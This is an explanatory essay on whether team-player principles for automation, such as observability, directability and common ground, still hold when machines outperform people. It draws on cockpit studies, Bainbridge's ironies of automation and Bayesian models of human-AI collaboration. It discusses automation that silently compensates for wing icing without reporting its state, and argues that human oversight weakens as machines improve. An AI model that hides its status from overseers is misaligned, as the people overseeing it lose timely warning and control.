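# Do the rules for making automation a team player still hold when the machine is more competent than its human partner?

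## What does it mean for a machine to be a team player?

In cognitive systems engineering, a team player is a machine that coordinates with the people who work beside it. They can see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it when conditions change. The field studies and designs systems in which people and machines perceive, decide and act as a unit. Much of its evidence comes from airliner cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where automation (machinery or software that does work people used to do) handles most of the routine work and a crew's misunderstanding of the machine can be fatal.

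*Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) traces the field to European research on human–machine systems in the 1970s and to a 1983 paper by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Hollnagel and colleagues used event reports, interviews and simulator recordings to try to develop a general account of how control-room operators handle a disturbance.

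In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, reprinted from 1983), Hollnagel and Woods describe a cognitive system as one that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and adjust its actions. Operators fit this definition, and so do some machines. Operators have a mental model of the machine, and the machine's design reflects an image of the operator, made up of the designers' assumptions about who would use it. Hollnagel and Woods want designers to make that image match the actual operators.

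A person and a machine working together form a joint cognitive system, and cognitive systems engineers judge the performance of the whole. According to Sanderson, Woods's reason is that people, their tools and the world they act on are too entangled for anyone to study each alone and then add up the results. There is also a more practical reason. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that many joint systems work only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate badly, although investigators have traditionally blamed "human error" when such systems fail. If they are right, a machine's good record in service owes a good deal to people compensating for its flaws, and a test of the machine alone would miss both this compensation and the need for it.

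### Observability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods want designers to build observability and directability into automation from the beginning. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process it controls. Directability means people can redirect the machine fluently when they see a need to.

A simulator study by Sarter and Woods, described in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), shows what happens when automation is not a team player. A pilot programs a descent towards one runway, with altitude limits for several points on the way down. Air traffic control then moves the landing to the parallel runway, and the pilot enters the change. The software accepts the new runway but deletes the altitude limits, which still apply. The only sign is that two indications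 disappear from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened. The other 14 noticed at some point, but 12 of them could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

The 12 are more instructive than the 4. They saw the problem and had every means of correcting it, since they could simply have typed the limits in again. They saw it too late. So directability depends on observability in a rather literal way: a control is of use only to somebody who knows, in time, that there is a reason to touch it. (A human co-pilot would have kept the limits in mind, because anyone who understands what the limits are for knows that a change of runway leaves them standing.)

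### The four requirements of joint activity

Klein and colleagues based their account of teamwork on the psychologist Herbert Clark's study of how two people manage a conversation, and tried it out on relay races, highway traffic and high-school football coaching. They call what these have in common "joint activity": the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends on what the others do, so two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet. They also quote Woods, who puts it more bluntly: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all."

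Joint activity then makes four demands on everyone in it.

The Basic Compact is the agreement, often tacit, to work towards shared goals and to signal when one can no longer do so. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers leaving a party. Bob does not know the way home, so he follows Alice, who does. If Alice has agreed to this, she will give up some of her own convenience for the convoy by driving more slowly, not weaving through traffic and not taking short cuts. If a friend arranged it and Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed, a few odd turns down side streets may convince him that she is lost, and he may drop out while she circles back to look for him. Under the compact, either driver may leave the convoy for good reason, as long as they tell the other.

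Mutual predictability means that each party can predict what the others will do well enough to plan its own actions. Teams usually get it from long practice together. Organisations with high staff turnover use written procedures to make up for the lack of practice.

To work as a team, each party must be able to change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities shift. This is called mutual directability.

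Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and keep repairing. It lets a relay runner shout "stick" and have a teammate put a hand back for the baton. Klein and colleagues insist on the repair because people see different data and interpret events differently, so common ground erodes all the time. They describe one especially treacherous way of losing it. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other does not realize he is supposed to know it, so he never asks, and the first person takes his silence as proof that he knows.

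Because these requirements are mutual, a machine that meets them has to be predictable, accept direction, predict its human partners, and read their signals. Klein and colleagues found few machines designed even to attempt the last two.

### Ten challenges for designers

In their chapter, Klein and colleagues turn the four requirements into six challenges for designers of automation. In a shorter article later in 2004, the group divided the same material into ten challenges. Most of the examples below come from the chapter, and most concern people, because the requirements come from human teamwork. The examples for goal negotiation and planning show failures.

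| Challenge | What the machine must do | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept the shared goals and signal when it can no longer take part | The lead driver in a convoy tells the follower before turning off |
| 2. Adequate models | Keep track of what partners intend and whether they are in trouble | A waiting relay runner sees a tired teammate coming and starts more slowly |
| 3. Predictability | Act as partners expect, and anticipate them | Drivers glance away from the road, trusting the car ahead not to stop dead |
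| 4. Directability | Let people change its course or its limits | A supervisor tightens the limits on a faulty program without rewriting it |
| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Show its state, its targets and its next actions | Brake lights show the cars behind that a driver is slowing down |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Notice partners' signals and work out what they mean | A waltz dancer feels a partner's posture change and turns |
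| 7. Goal negotiation | Make its goals known and revise them with others | A traveller wants the least confusing route, and the navigation service offers only the fastest, the shortest or one without highways |
| 8. Collaborative planning | Keep every plan open to revision by the team | A controller cancels a flight's detour without knowing why the dispatcher ordered it, and storms trap the aircraft |
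| 9. Attention management | Point partners to what matters without flooding them | A brigade commander radios a staff member to make sure he has seen a change on the shared display |
| 10. Cost control | Keep the effort of coordination low | A relay team covers 400 metres with four runners, because 24 would lose too much time in handovers |

A designer cannot fully meet all ten challenges at once, because some of them conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder for the operator to predict, and Klein and colleagues expect operators to be reluctant to adapt in return. Every signal that makes a machine more observable also takes a little of somebody's attention, and the tenth challenge is to keep such demands low.

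The chapter makes a fairly concrete proposal for directability. People set "policies", which limit what a software agent may do, and a separate mechanism outside the agent enforces them. Operators can then change the limits while the agent is running, and a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself.

The blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* judges today's AI agents against the second and sixth challenges on the list and finds them poor team players. This is an observer's judgement that nobody has tested, but it shows that engineers still use the 2004 vocabulary when an AI system is awkward to work with.

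### Ice on the wing

Wing icing is the clearest example of why the field wants machines to be team players. Suppose ice builds up on an aircraft's wings while the automation is flying. Ice reduces lift, so if one wing collects more of it than the other, the aircraft tends to roll towards that wing. The automation corrects for the roll, and corrects harder as the ice thickens and the imbalance grows. The aircraft stays on course throughout, and nothing in the cockpit shows how much the automation is correcting or how close it is to its limit.

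Eventually the automation nears the limit of its authority, the most control it can apply. The crew must then take over an aircraft that is badly out of balance, with no time to learn why. They may take over too late or unprepared, and the aircraft lurches as control changes hands. Klein and colleagues call this a bumpy transfer of control. They say the general problem has played a part in several accidents and incidents but do not analyze a particular flight, so the example shows how such failures unfold but not how common they are.

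Common ground failed first, because the crew believed the flight was normal and the automation's silence seemed to confirm it, as in the pattern described above. Predictability failed too, since nobody can anticipate a handover whose cause is hidden. The automation also broke the Basic Compact's rule about leaving the joint activity, because it gave no useful warning that it was nearing the limit of what it could handle. Of the ten challenges, it most clearly failed at revealing its status and managing attention.

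Directability is an unusual case because the crew could have taken the controls at any moment, but they had no reason to until the good time to do it had passed.

The automation did its own job well almost to the end. An equally silent system with more authority would have surprised the crew later, and would probably have handed over an aircraft in worse shape. In a well-coordinated human crew, the pilot flying would have said early on that the aircraft was taking more and more effort to hold level.

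Designers usually respond to this problem with an alarm that sounds when a threshold is crossed. Klein and colleagues criticize this approach because a fixed threshold nearly always triggers the alarm too early, so that the machine interrupts constantly, or too late. When designers have added a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, operators have usually removed it as a nuisance. Sarter and her colleagues had more success with signals felt on the skin, which let operators stay loosely aware of what the automation is doing and attend only to what seems unusual.

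Human crews can have this problem too. In another simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a broken gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would lighten the wing and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. Watching the tape afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he could keep it level, so he had answered honestly. Like the automation on the icy wing, a competent pilot had been compensating for a problem without reporting it. The captain could at least question him, though, as he could not question the automation, and a better question would have brought out the answer.

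### Dividing the work instead

An older and simpler way to decide what a machine should do is to list what people and machines each do best and assign tasks accordingly. The classic list appeared in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It lists six advantages for people, including improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and five for machines, including speed, routine work and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

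Dekker and Woods (2002) object in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that giving a task to a machine changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so the strengths on the list shift once anyone acts on it. They would rather designers ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that its central rule captures the most important regularity of automation: if the machine surpasses the human, the function must be automated, and otherwise there is no sense in automating it. They add that talk of teamwork gives an engineer no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function, which seems a fair complaint. They also point out that Fitts and his co-authors had already warned against assuming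 that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down, a warning that more or less described the icing problem half a century early.

The two camps are partly addressing different questions, though. De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a theory of the allocation decisions engineers actually make, and say that, as such a theory, it is not meant to guide design. Dekker and Woods ask what happens to people after such a decision. Fitts himself later called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

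The disagreement becomes sharper as machines improve. If a machine overtakes people on every item of Fitts's list, a literal reader of Fitts would give it every task. Klein and colleagues, who could imagine a future machine teammate only as something like a young child, did not have to face that case. Johnson and Vera (2019) hold that a more intelligent system needs more skill at collaboration, which they admit sounds counterintuitive. But the crew on the icy aircraft needed to know about the ice because they would soon have to take over in conditions the automation could no longer handle. Their example leaves open what a crew would need to know if the machine flew better than they did, in ice as well as everywhere else.

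## Did the principles assume that the human knows more than the machine?

Klein and colleagues assumed that people would be better than machines, mostly at teamwork and only occasionally at the work itself. They compared a future machine teammate to a young child or a novice, meaning that it would take language and events too literally, anticipate poorly, miss nuance and have a weak grasp of what matters in an interaction. A machine could have most of these failings and still be better than everyone on its team at a task such as chess.

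Klein and colleagues also cited Charles Billings and David Woods, who argued that an "inherent asymmetry in coordinative competencies" between people and machines would always cause difficulties for designers. Coordinative competence includes reading a partner's pauses and pacing, working out what the partner is trying to do, and adjusting to it. The remark comes in a passage on machines that cannot read their operators' signals. Klein and colleagues then describe researchers who hoped to narrow the gap by inferring an operator's mental state from physiological measurements, which would do little to help a machine that flew badly. In the field's own example of the icy wing, the automation flew well but coordinated badly, so it had one skill without the other.

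In their convoy example, Alice, the partner who must stay easy to follow, is also the one who knows the way. If a machine took her place, the Basic Compact would still make sense for as long as Bob, the driver behind, had a car of his own to drive. (If the machine could drive both cars home, nobody would need a convoy.)

Directability does assume some knowledge of the task, because people must be able to tell when the machine needs redirecting. The "policies" that Klein and colleagues propose require it too, since operators are to base them on their own appraisal of the agent's competence in a given situation. An expert can easily make these judgments about a narrow program, but they are much harder for someone whose machine does the whole job better than they do.

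### Pilots and a flawed adviser

Who knows more became a practical question with expert systems, programs that give the kind of advice people would otherwise get from a specialist. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied technicians who used one for troubleshooting. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which the program was better than the pilots at one part of the job and worse at another.

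In one study, 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying were asked to change the route of an aircraft in flight to deal with bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, ten pilots to a version, and worked through the same four cases. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third did all this and also proposed its own route as soon as it detected a problem.

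One case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the program would recommend a poor route. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it counted a gap between forecast storms as safe. It proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms over Texas, where summer storms are known for growing with little warning. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose this route. Three of ten chose it when they could ask the program for a route, and four of ten when the program proposed it unasked.

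The groups are small, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as one against four about three times in ten, by Fisher's exact test. How the pilots reached their choice is better evidence. Nine of the ten who received the unrequested proposal worked out at least one quite different route in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so they were hardly accepting the computer's answer blindly. Several drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence near the end of it, rejected it for that one fault and fell back on the computer's proposal. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

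So an experienced pilot could know that a forecast can be wrong, which is knowledge the program lacked, and still fail to use it. Layton and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, based on an earlier case. Pilots who sketch a route have to choose each leg in turn, so they zoom in on the map and see how close the next leg comes to the storm. The pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

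The computer could also have produced the western route. By default it avoided all turbulence and rain, but when a pilot allowed a little of each, it proposed that route. Directability therefore helped here, but only if the pilot already suspected that the first answer was bad.

In another case the computer was clearly the better planner. A line of storms lay across the route from Oakland to Joliet, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. All ten pilots who received a proposal went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one. Four of the ten who had to sketch their own routes went south, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind map. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot with no computer proposals avoided the trap by flying east around the entire storm, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

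Layton and colleagues concluded that it is "too simplistic" to limit automation just to keep people involved, because people make errors too. They argued that designers must assume that both the designer and the user are fallible. Woods sat on the committee for the dissertation behind this work, so someone close to the source of the team-player principles knew the idea that the human might be the weaker planner ten years before the 2004 list. But the study's case for keeping pilots at all depended on the technology of the time. Layton and colleagues held that full automation was infeasible "given the current state of technology", since no adequate method existed for reasoning about such uncertain events or for trading off safety, cost and comfort. A program that reasoned well about forecasts would remove much of that case.

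### Bainbridge's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) had already considered a machine that outperforms its operator. She wrote about industrial process control, where operators monitor plants that mostly run themselves. She noticed that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

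She argues that an operator monitoring a process must know how it should behave. In a batch process the right values change from minute to minute, so the operator needs special training or a display of the expected values. But a computer that can generate those values can also compare them with the actual ones and sound the alarm. The operator can then contribute only by checking the computer.

Bainbridge argues that this check fails too, and that the operator has been given "an impossible task". Where designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person can, using more dimensions and more exact criteria, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge in general terms whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not adequate, the operator has no sound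 basis for that judgement either.

Bainbridge treats two difficulties as one here. The first is speed, which has a partial remedy. She says that if an operator really must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. Klein and colleagues worried that a machine's signals would use up people's attention. Bainbridge's remedy adds another drawback to observability, because the operator may have to accept worse control of the plant in order to follow what the computer is doing.

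The other difficulty is judgement, and slowing the machine down does little to help with it. An operator may follow every step of a decision and still have no grounds for rejecting it. Bainbridge seems to assume that people who cannot make a decision well cannot judge it well. This is not true of every task, since many people who could never finish a crossword can see that the completed answers fit. Her assumption is much harder to dispute for a chemical plant, where there is no such clear sign that an answer is right.

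Checking a computer's decisions can hurt performance even when the operator is capable. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which the system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer's added to their workload.

She still expected human operators to stay, for reasons other than efficiency. Automating some modes of operation costs more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. But for failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response that did not depend on the operator. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

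### Five reasons for keeping people in the loop

The early literature offers at least five reasons for making automation a team player. Writers tend to mention several together, but a more competent machine affects the reasons differently.

- **Limits:** the machine fails outside the conditions its designers planned for.
- **Recognition:** the person can tell when it is failing.
- **Takeover:** the person can do the job when the machine cannot.
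- **Private information:** the person has information that the machine lacks.
- **Human goals:** the purposes belong to people, and so does the responsibility for what happens.

A machine that is more competent than its human partner on average across a domain can still do worse in some cases, and these may be serious. Such cases usually just come up less often when the machine is stronger.

The human's ability to recognize the machine's errors suffers most, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. An expert can spot many of a mediocre machine's errors by comparing its answers with their own. Once the machine is better than the expert, the expert is more often the one who is wrong when their answers differ.

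A person can take over from a machine if they are good enough to do the job, even if the machine does it better. A pilot who flies less smoothly than the autopilot can still land the aircraft. The case for human takeover disappears when the work is too hard or too fast for any unaided person, and there can even be reason for the machine to take over from the person. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research by a US expert committee, describes a system in fighter aircraft that takes the controls from the pilot when a collision with the ground is imminent. The system has reportedly saved several lives, although the committee notes that it may also make pilots complacent.

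Private information has little to do with ability. A crew may know that a passenger has fallen ill when even a very capable route planner lacks that information. The planner needs access to it, through another sensor or a message from the cabin, for example. The San Antonio case was different because the program lacked a general understanding of forecasts. Better design could have supplied that in advance, and a stronger machine would probably have it.

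Human goals still matter however skilled the machine becomes. In the last case studied by Layton and colleagues, a storm near Dallas was drifting north-east. Passing north of it was quickest, while passing south took three more minutes and about 2% more fuel but kept the aircraft out of the storm's path. Ten of the 30 pilots went south. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, and took this as a reason to let people explore routes of their own. A better planner could estimate the risk more precisely, but it could not settle by calculation alone how much fuel a given reduction in risk is worth to the airline and its passengers.

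Most of the principles rest on more than one of these reasons:

| Principle | What it rests on | What a stronger machine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Limits and recognition, when the aim is to catch errors; human goals, when somebody must answer for the result | People catch fewer errors by watching, but still have to answer for the result |
| Directability | Limits and recognition, when the aim is to correct a mistake; human goals, when people want something different | Corrections become riskier; changes of purpose do not |
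| Basic Compact | Limits and takeover, for the warning that the machine is about to drop out; human goals, for the agreement itself | The warning helps only if someone can still take over or stop the process safely |
| Common ground | Private information on either side | Little, unless the machine also gains access to what the person knows |
| Mutual predictability | None of the five: the person only needs work of their own that depends on the machine | Nothing, until the machine does all the work |
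| Keeping people engaged | Recognition and takeover | Both reasons weaken, so this principle is the most exposed |

Directability covers two different acts. An operator who tells a route planner "you have misread the weather" is claiming to know better than the machine. One who says "we need to land sooner, a passenger is ill" is supplying a fact and a purpose, and can be right without any skill at route planning. The 2004 texts use one word for both because a supervisor who knew the job could do either. When the machine is more competent than the operator, correcting its judgment will often make the result worse, but giving it new facts and purposes remains as useful as before.

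Unlike the other principles, predictability doesn't depend on the human knowing more than the machine. Drivers want to know what the car ahead will do just as much when the other driver is better than they are. Johnson and Vera make a similar argument when they warn that machines do not become simpler to use as they become smarter. They say that technology that fits badly with people's work can require more staff, training and expertise. That would be a good reason to design better teammates even if the machine never made a mistake, though it assumes that people still have to work with the machine.

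### Every machine has limits

Defenders of the principles can reply that even a very capable machine isn't ready for everything, because its designers gave it a finite model of an open-ended world. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that the knowledge and reasoning in such a program are likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. Designers can't fix this by listing the situations they failed to foresee because, as Layton and colleagues remark, they would have designed for any they could list. Unforeseen situations will therefore arise, and someone needs to be ready to handle them.

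The premise that the machine will meet surprises seems right, and it would remain right for machines much better than today's. But people have limits too, so this is a reason to have a person ready to handle surprises only if they are less unexpected for the person than for the machine. Layton and colleagues, for example, had predicted that pilots who received ready-made routes would think less about the uncertainty of forecasts. They then designed a case in which exactly this happened, but they did not foresee it because they had overlooked the uncertainty themselves.

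In a hypothetical example, a person reviews 1,000 of a machine's decisions and corrects half of its errors. The person also rejects one in 20 of the good decisions, and replaces half of those with wrong ones. If the machine makes 200 errors, the person removes 100 and adds 20, so the total falls to 120. If a better machine makes only 10 errors, the person removes 5 and adds about 25, so the total rises to about 30. The review now does more harm than good, even though the person is as good as before and the better machine still has limits.

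The count gives every error equal weight. If one of the five errors removed would have destroyed an aircraft and the 25 new ones each waste a little fuel, the review is well worth having. The defence is therefore strongest where failures are rare and terrible and people can recognise them. But people are worst at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

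This problem gets worse as machines improve. The National Academies review quotes engineer Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", that as automation becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to take over when they must. The committee expects people to monitor AI systems poorly. It adds that transparency helps only once somebody is paying attention to the system, so more observability would not solve the problem by itself. The committee calls for research into ways to detect unusual events and situations that the AI system's training has not covered, and to help people understand such situations quickly.

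The limits of every machine therefore justify some safeguards much better than others. They are a good reason to build machines that fail obviously, as Bainbridge recommends, and that raise an alarm when they begin to compensate for something unusual. They also support automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. None of these safeguards requires a person who understands the process better than the machine does. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because nobody can stop it while working out what is wrong. There the argument supports having either a capable human or a second system that can land the aircraft safely, but a designer cannot tell from the existence of surprises which would do better.

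### Human leadership in 2025

Recent writers still cite the machine's weakness as a reason for the human to lead. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) review devices such as robotic arms that people steer with muscle or brain signals. They want the human to lead because autonomous systems often lack general intelligence, common sense and a nuanced grasp of human values. They also say that human leadership preserves accountability and the user's sense of controlling their own actions, and neither reason depends on the machine being weak.

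Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, similarly insists that people must keep the leading role and the final decision. One of the supporting claims is that machines cannot imitate high-order human cognition, for which Xu cites a paper from 2017. That is thin support by now. But Xu also expects AI systems to gain more of the abilities they lack, and wants people to stay in charge in the long run all the same, partly out of concern that they could lose control of autonomous systems. The conclusion evidently does not hang on the claim about cognition. (Xu is also a co-author of the chapter by Farhadi and colleagues, so the two texts are not independent signs of what the field believes.)

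The engineering that Farhadi and colleagues describe gives a better reason for human leadership than the machine's lack of common sense. Many of these devices blend the two partners' inputs into a single command:

command = (1 − α) × human input + α × machine input

The number α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. In adaptive systems, α can change from moment to moment. It typically rises with the machine's confidence in its estimate of what the user is trying to do, and it may also depend on safety factors such as the distance to an obstacle.

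A robotic arm may be far steadier than the person steering it, but it still has to infer which cup on the table the person wants, mainly from noisy signals from the person's body. Greater skill at grasping cups would not help with that. If the arm's inference improved, α would rise and the machine would do more and more of the moving, while the person would still choose the cup.

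## When does a weaker person improve a stronger machine's answer?

Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 questions right and a person gets 80 right. Whether the person can help depends on whether they are right where the machine is wrong. If the person is right on all ten questions the machine gets wrong, at least one of them has the correct answer to every question, but somebody still has to pick the right answer whenever the two differ. If the person is right only where the machine is also right, the person adds nothing.

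How much the person can correct the machine's answer therefore depends on what information the person has that the machine lacks, such as news that a passenger has fallen ill. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically and also allows for people using the machine's advice badly.

### When two opinions rest on the same evidence

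One of their examples concerns a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because there are so many healthy patients to flag by mistake. If both flag the same patient after looking at different evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

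Suppose instead that both rely on the same blood test, so they always flag the same patients. The second flag adds no information, and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI system's agreement as independent confirmation will still believe it is 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made it, and their model assumes a person who always does.

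### The model

The person in the model has to estimate a quantity, for example the number of days until a patient can go home. The world contains many small, equally informative pieces of evidence about the answer, which Amin and colleagues call cues. The person has some of the cues and the machine has some, and each forms an estimate by averaging its own. Four numbers then describe the situation:

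- P, the precision of the starting estimate that anybody would make before looking at the evidence, such as the average stay for patients of this kind
- H, the precision of the person's evidence
- M, the precision of the machine's evidence
- λ (lambda), the overlap, which is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has

Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. An estimate with a precision of 1 has a typical error of one day, and one with a precision of 2 has a typical error of about 0.7 days. Precision is proportional to the number of cues, so a machine with twice as many cues as the person has twice the precision.

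Amin and colleagues score each answer by its expected squared error, which they call the loss. Lower is better. The person and the machine, working separately, each combine their own evidence with the starting estimate:

person alone = 1 / (P + H)

machine alone = 1 / (P + M)

The assisted human sees the machine's estimate and takes a weighted average of everything. The weights are P/T for the starting estimate, H/T for the person's own and M/T for the machine's, where T = P + H + M. These would be the best possible weights if the person and the machine had no cues in common, and the loss would then be 1/T. But when they share cues they also share errors, and shared errors do not cancel out in an average. This adds a second term:

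assisted human = 1/T + 2λM/T²

The second term disappears when the overlap is zero, because the person's assumption of independence is then correct.

Setting the assisted human's loss equal to the machine's gives the precision at which the two do equally well:

threshold = [H − 2λP + √((H − 2λP)² + 8λH(P + H))] / 4λ

Above it, the machine alone beats the assisted human. The threshold falls as overlap rises.

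### A worked example

In one case that Amin and colleagues plot, P and H are both 1 and the overlap is 0.45, which puts the threshold at about 1.55. The table gives the losses for a machine slightly better than the person and for one twice as precise. Its last two rows show what better uses of the same evidence would achieve.

| Who decides | Loss at machine precision 1.2 | Loss at machine precision 2.0 |
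|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Machine alone | 0.455 | 0.333 |
| Assisted human | 0.418 | 0.363 |
| Perfect user of the advice | 0.403 | 0.331 |
| Both partners' cues pooled | 0.376 | 0.323 |

At 1.2, a weaker person improves a stronger machine's answer, which is called complementarity, despite double-counting nearly half of what the machine contributes. At 2.0, the same person making the same mistake does worse than the machine would alone. Assistance still cuts the person's loss from 0.500 to 0.363, so anyone who compared people with and without the machine would call it a success and might never think to test the machine by itself.

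The perfect user knows all four numbers and allows for the overlap exactly. Amin and colleagues do this by separating out the part of the machine's estimate that is new to the person. The new part has precision N:

N = (1 − λ)² / (1/M − λ²/H)

and the perfect user's loss is 1/(P + H + N). At a machine precision of 2.0, N is about 1.02 and the loss is about 0.331. A perfect user never does worse than the machine, since ignoring one's own opinion is always an option. But here the improvement on the machine's 0.333 is tiny. Training people to use advice perfectly would remove nearly all the harm they do at this level, and would leave almost no benefit from having them there.

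At 2.0, the assisted human gives 25% of the weight to the starting estimate, 25% to their own and 50% to the machine's, while the perfect user gives about 33%, 6% and 61%. The assisted human's mistake is double-counting the shared evidence, but it looks like stubbornness because they give their own opinion more than four times the weight it deserves. This fits fairly well with *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which found that people in its study responded too little to an AI system's predictions. The main reason was that they overrated their own information, and underrating the AI system mattered less.

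The bottom row of the table comes from counting cues. If the person has 100, a machine with a precision of 2.0 has 200, of which 90 are also the person's. Together they have 210, which would bring the loss down to 0.323. Even a perfect user can't get the loss that low from two finished estimates, because the user can't tell from an average which cues went into it. At a machine precision of 1.2 the gap is larger, with a loss of 0.376 from pooled cues against 0.403 from the two estimates. Partners can therefore do better by exchanging their evidence than by exchanging only their conclusions, which is an argument for common ground that doesn't depend on the machine being weak.

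### Is automation inevitable?

Amin and colleagues conclude that if people keep neglecting overlap while machines improve, "automation is inevitable". Their formula does give a finite threshold whenever there is any overlap, but whether a machine ever reaches it depends on how the overlap changes as the machine improves.

Amin and colleagues hold overlap fixed in their model. If a machine gathers cues at random from a stable pool, the share of those cues that the person already has should stay about the same. They therefore treat overlap as a property of the field of work and expect it to change little between generations of AI models, though they allow that it could change if machines gained access to new kinds of data or people changed how they work.

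But when the overlap is a fixed share of the machine's cues, a more precise machine has more of the person's cues. In the example, where the overlap is 0.45, a machine with a precision of 1.2 has 54 of the person's 100 cues, so the person has 46 that the machine lacks. The machine has about 70 at the threshold, 90 at a precision of 2.0, and all 100 at about 2.22. It can't share more cues than the person has, so for a fixed overlap λ, its precision can't exceed H/λ, where H is the person's precision.

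Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) state this cap explicitly in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a companion paper from the same group on yes-or-no decisions. They note that at the cap the machine's evidence is worth as much as the whole team's, and that the threshold always comes before the cap. The model therefore reaches automation only because it assumes that a better machine absorbs more and more of what the person knows, which would leave the person little to add.

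Suppose instead that the machine improves only by finding cues that the person lacks. It starts with a precision of 1.2 and 54 shared cues, and the shared cues stay at 54 however many others it adds. To see what happens, write S for the precision of the shared evidence, which equals λM. The machine alone then beats the assisted human when

2S(P + M) > H(P + H + M)

With S at 0.54, the assisted human falls behind the machine only when the machine's precision is above 11.5, compared with 1.55 before. If the machine has no more than half of the human's evidence (S ≤ H/2), this never happens, because the left side of the inequality stays below the right. The assisted human then stays ahead even while neglecting the correlation, but their lead shrinks towards zero as the machine's precision grows.

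Both kinds of growth seem possible. Everything relevant to a chess position is on the board, so a human player has no evidence that a stronger program lacks. A nurse who has talked with a patient may know things that no record contains, until someone records those conversations. "Inevitable" is too strong for work like the nurse's, where the threshold depends as much on access to information as on skill.

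### How much do people and machines overlap?

Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap with data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then after seeing an AI model's response. Their analysis covers 315 workers and 389 questions. The overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

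The two models differed in overlap on the same set of questions, which suggests that overlap doesn't depend only on the field. The stronger model overlapped less, as we would expect if much of its advantage came from knowing things the workers did not. But two models from 2024 are weak evidence of a trend.

The low figures probably also reflect the workers. Under the random-sampling assumption, the expected overlap equals the share of all available cues that the person has, regardless of the machine. Crowd workers have few of the cues for physics questions. An experienced physicist would have many more, so the overlap with the same machine would be higher, and the physicist's opinion would be both better and more redundant.

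With so little overlap, double-counting could have done little harm. The larger problem was trust, which Kong and colleagues add to the model as a number that scales the weight a person gives to the machine. The workers gave GPT-4o about a quarter of the ideal weight, and it was more accurate alone than they were with its help. In the formula for yes-or-no decisions, the threshold is almost eight times the person's own evidence if the person ignores an overlap of 0.07 but trusts the machine fully. At the workers' level of trust, it drops to about twice the person's own evidence.

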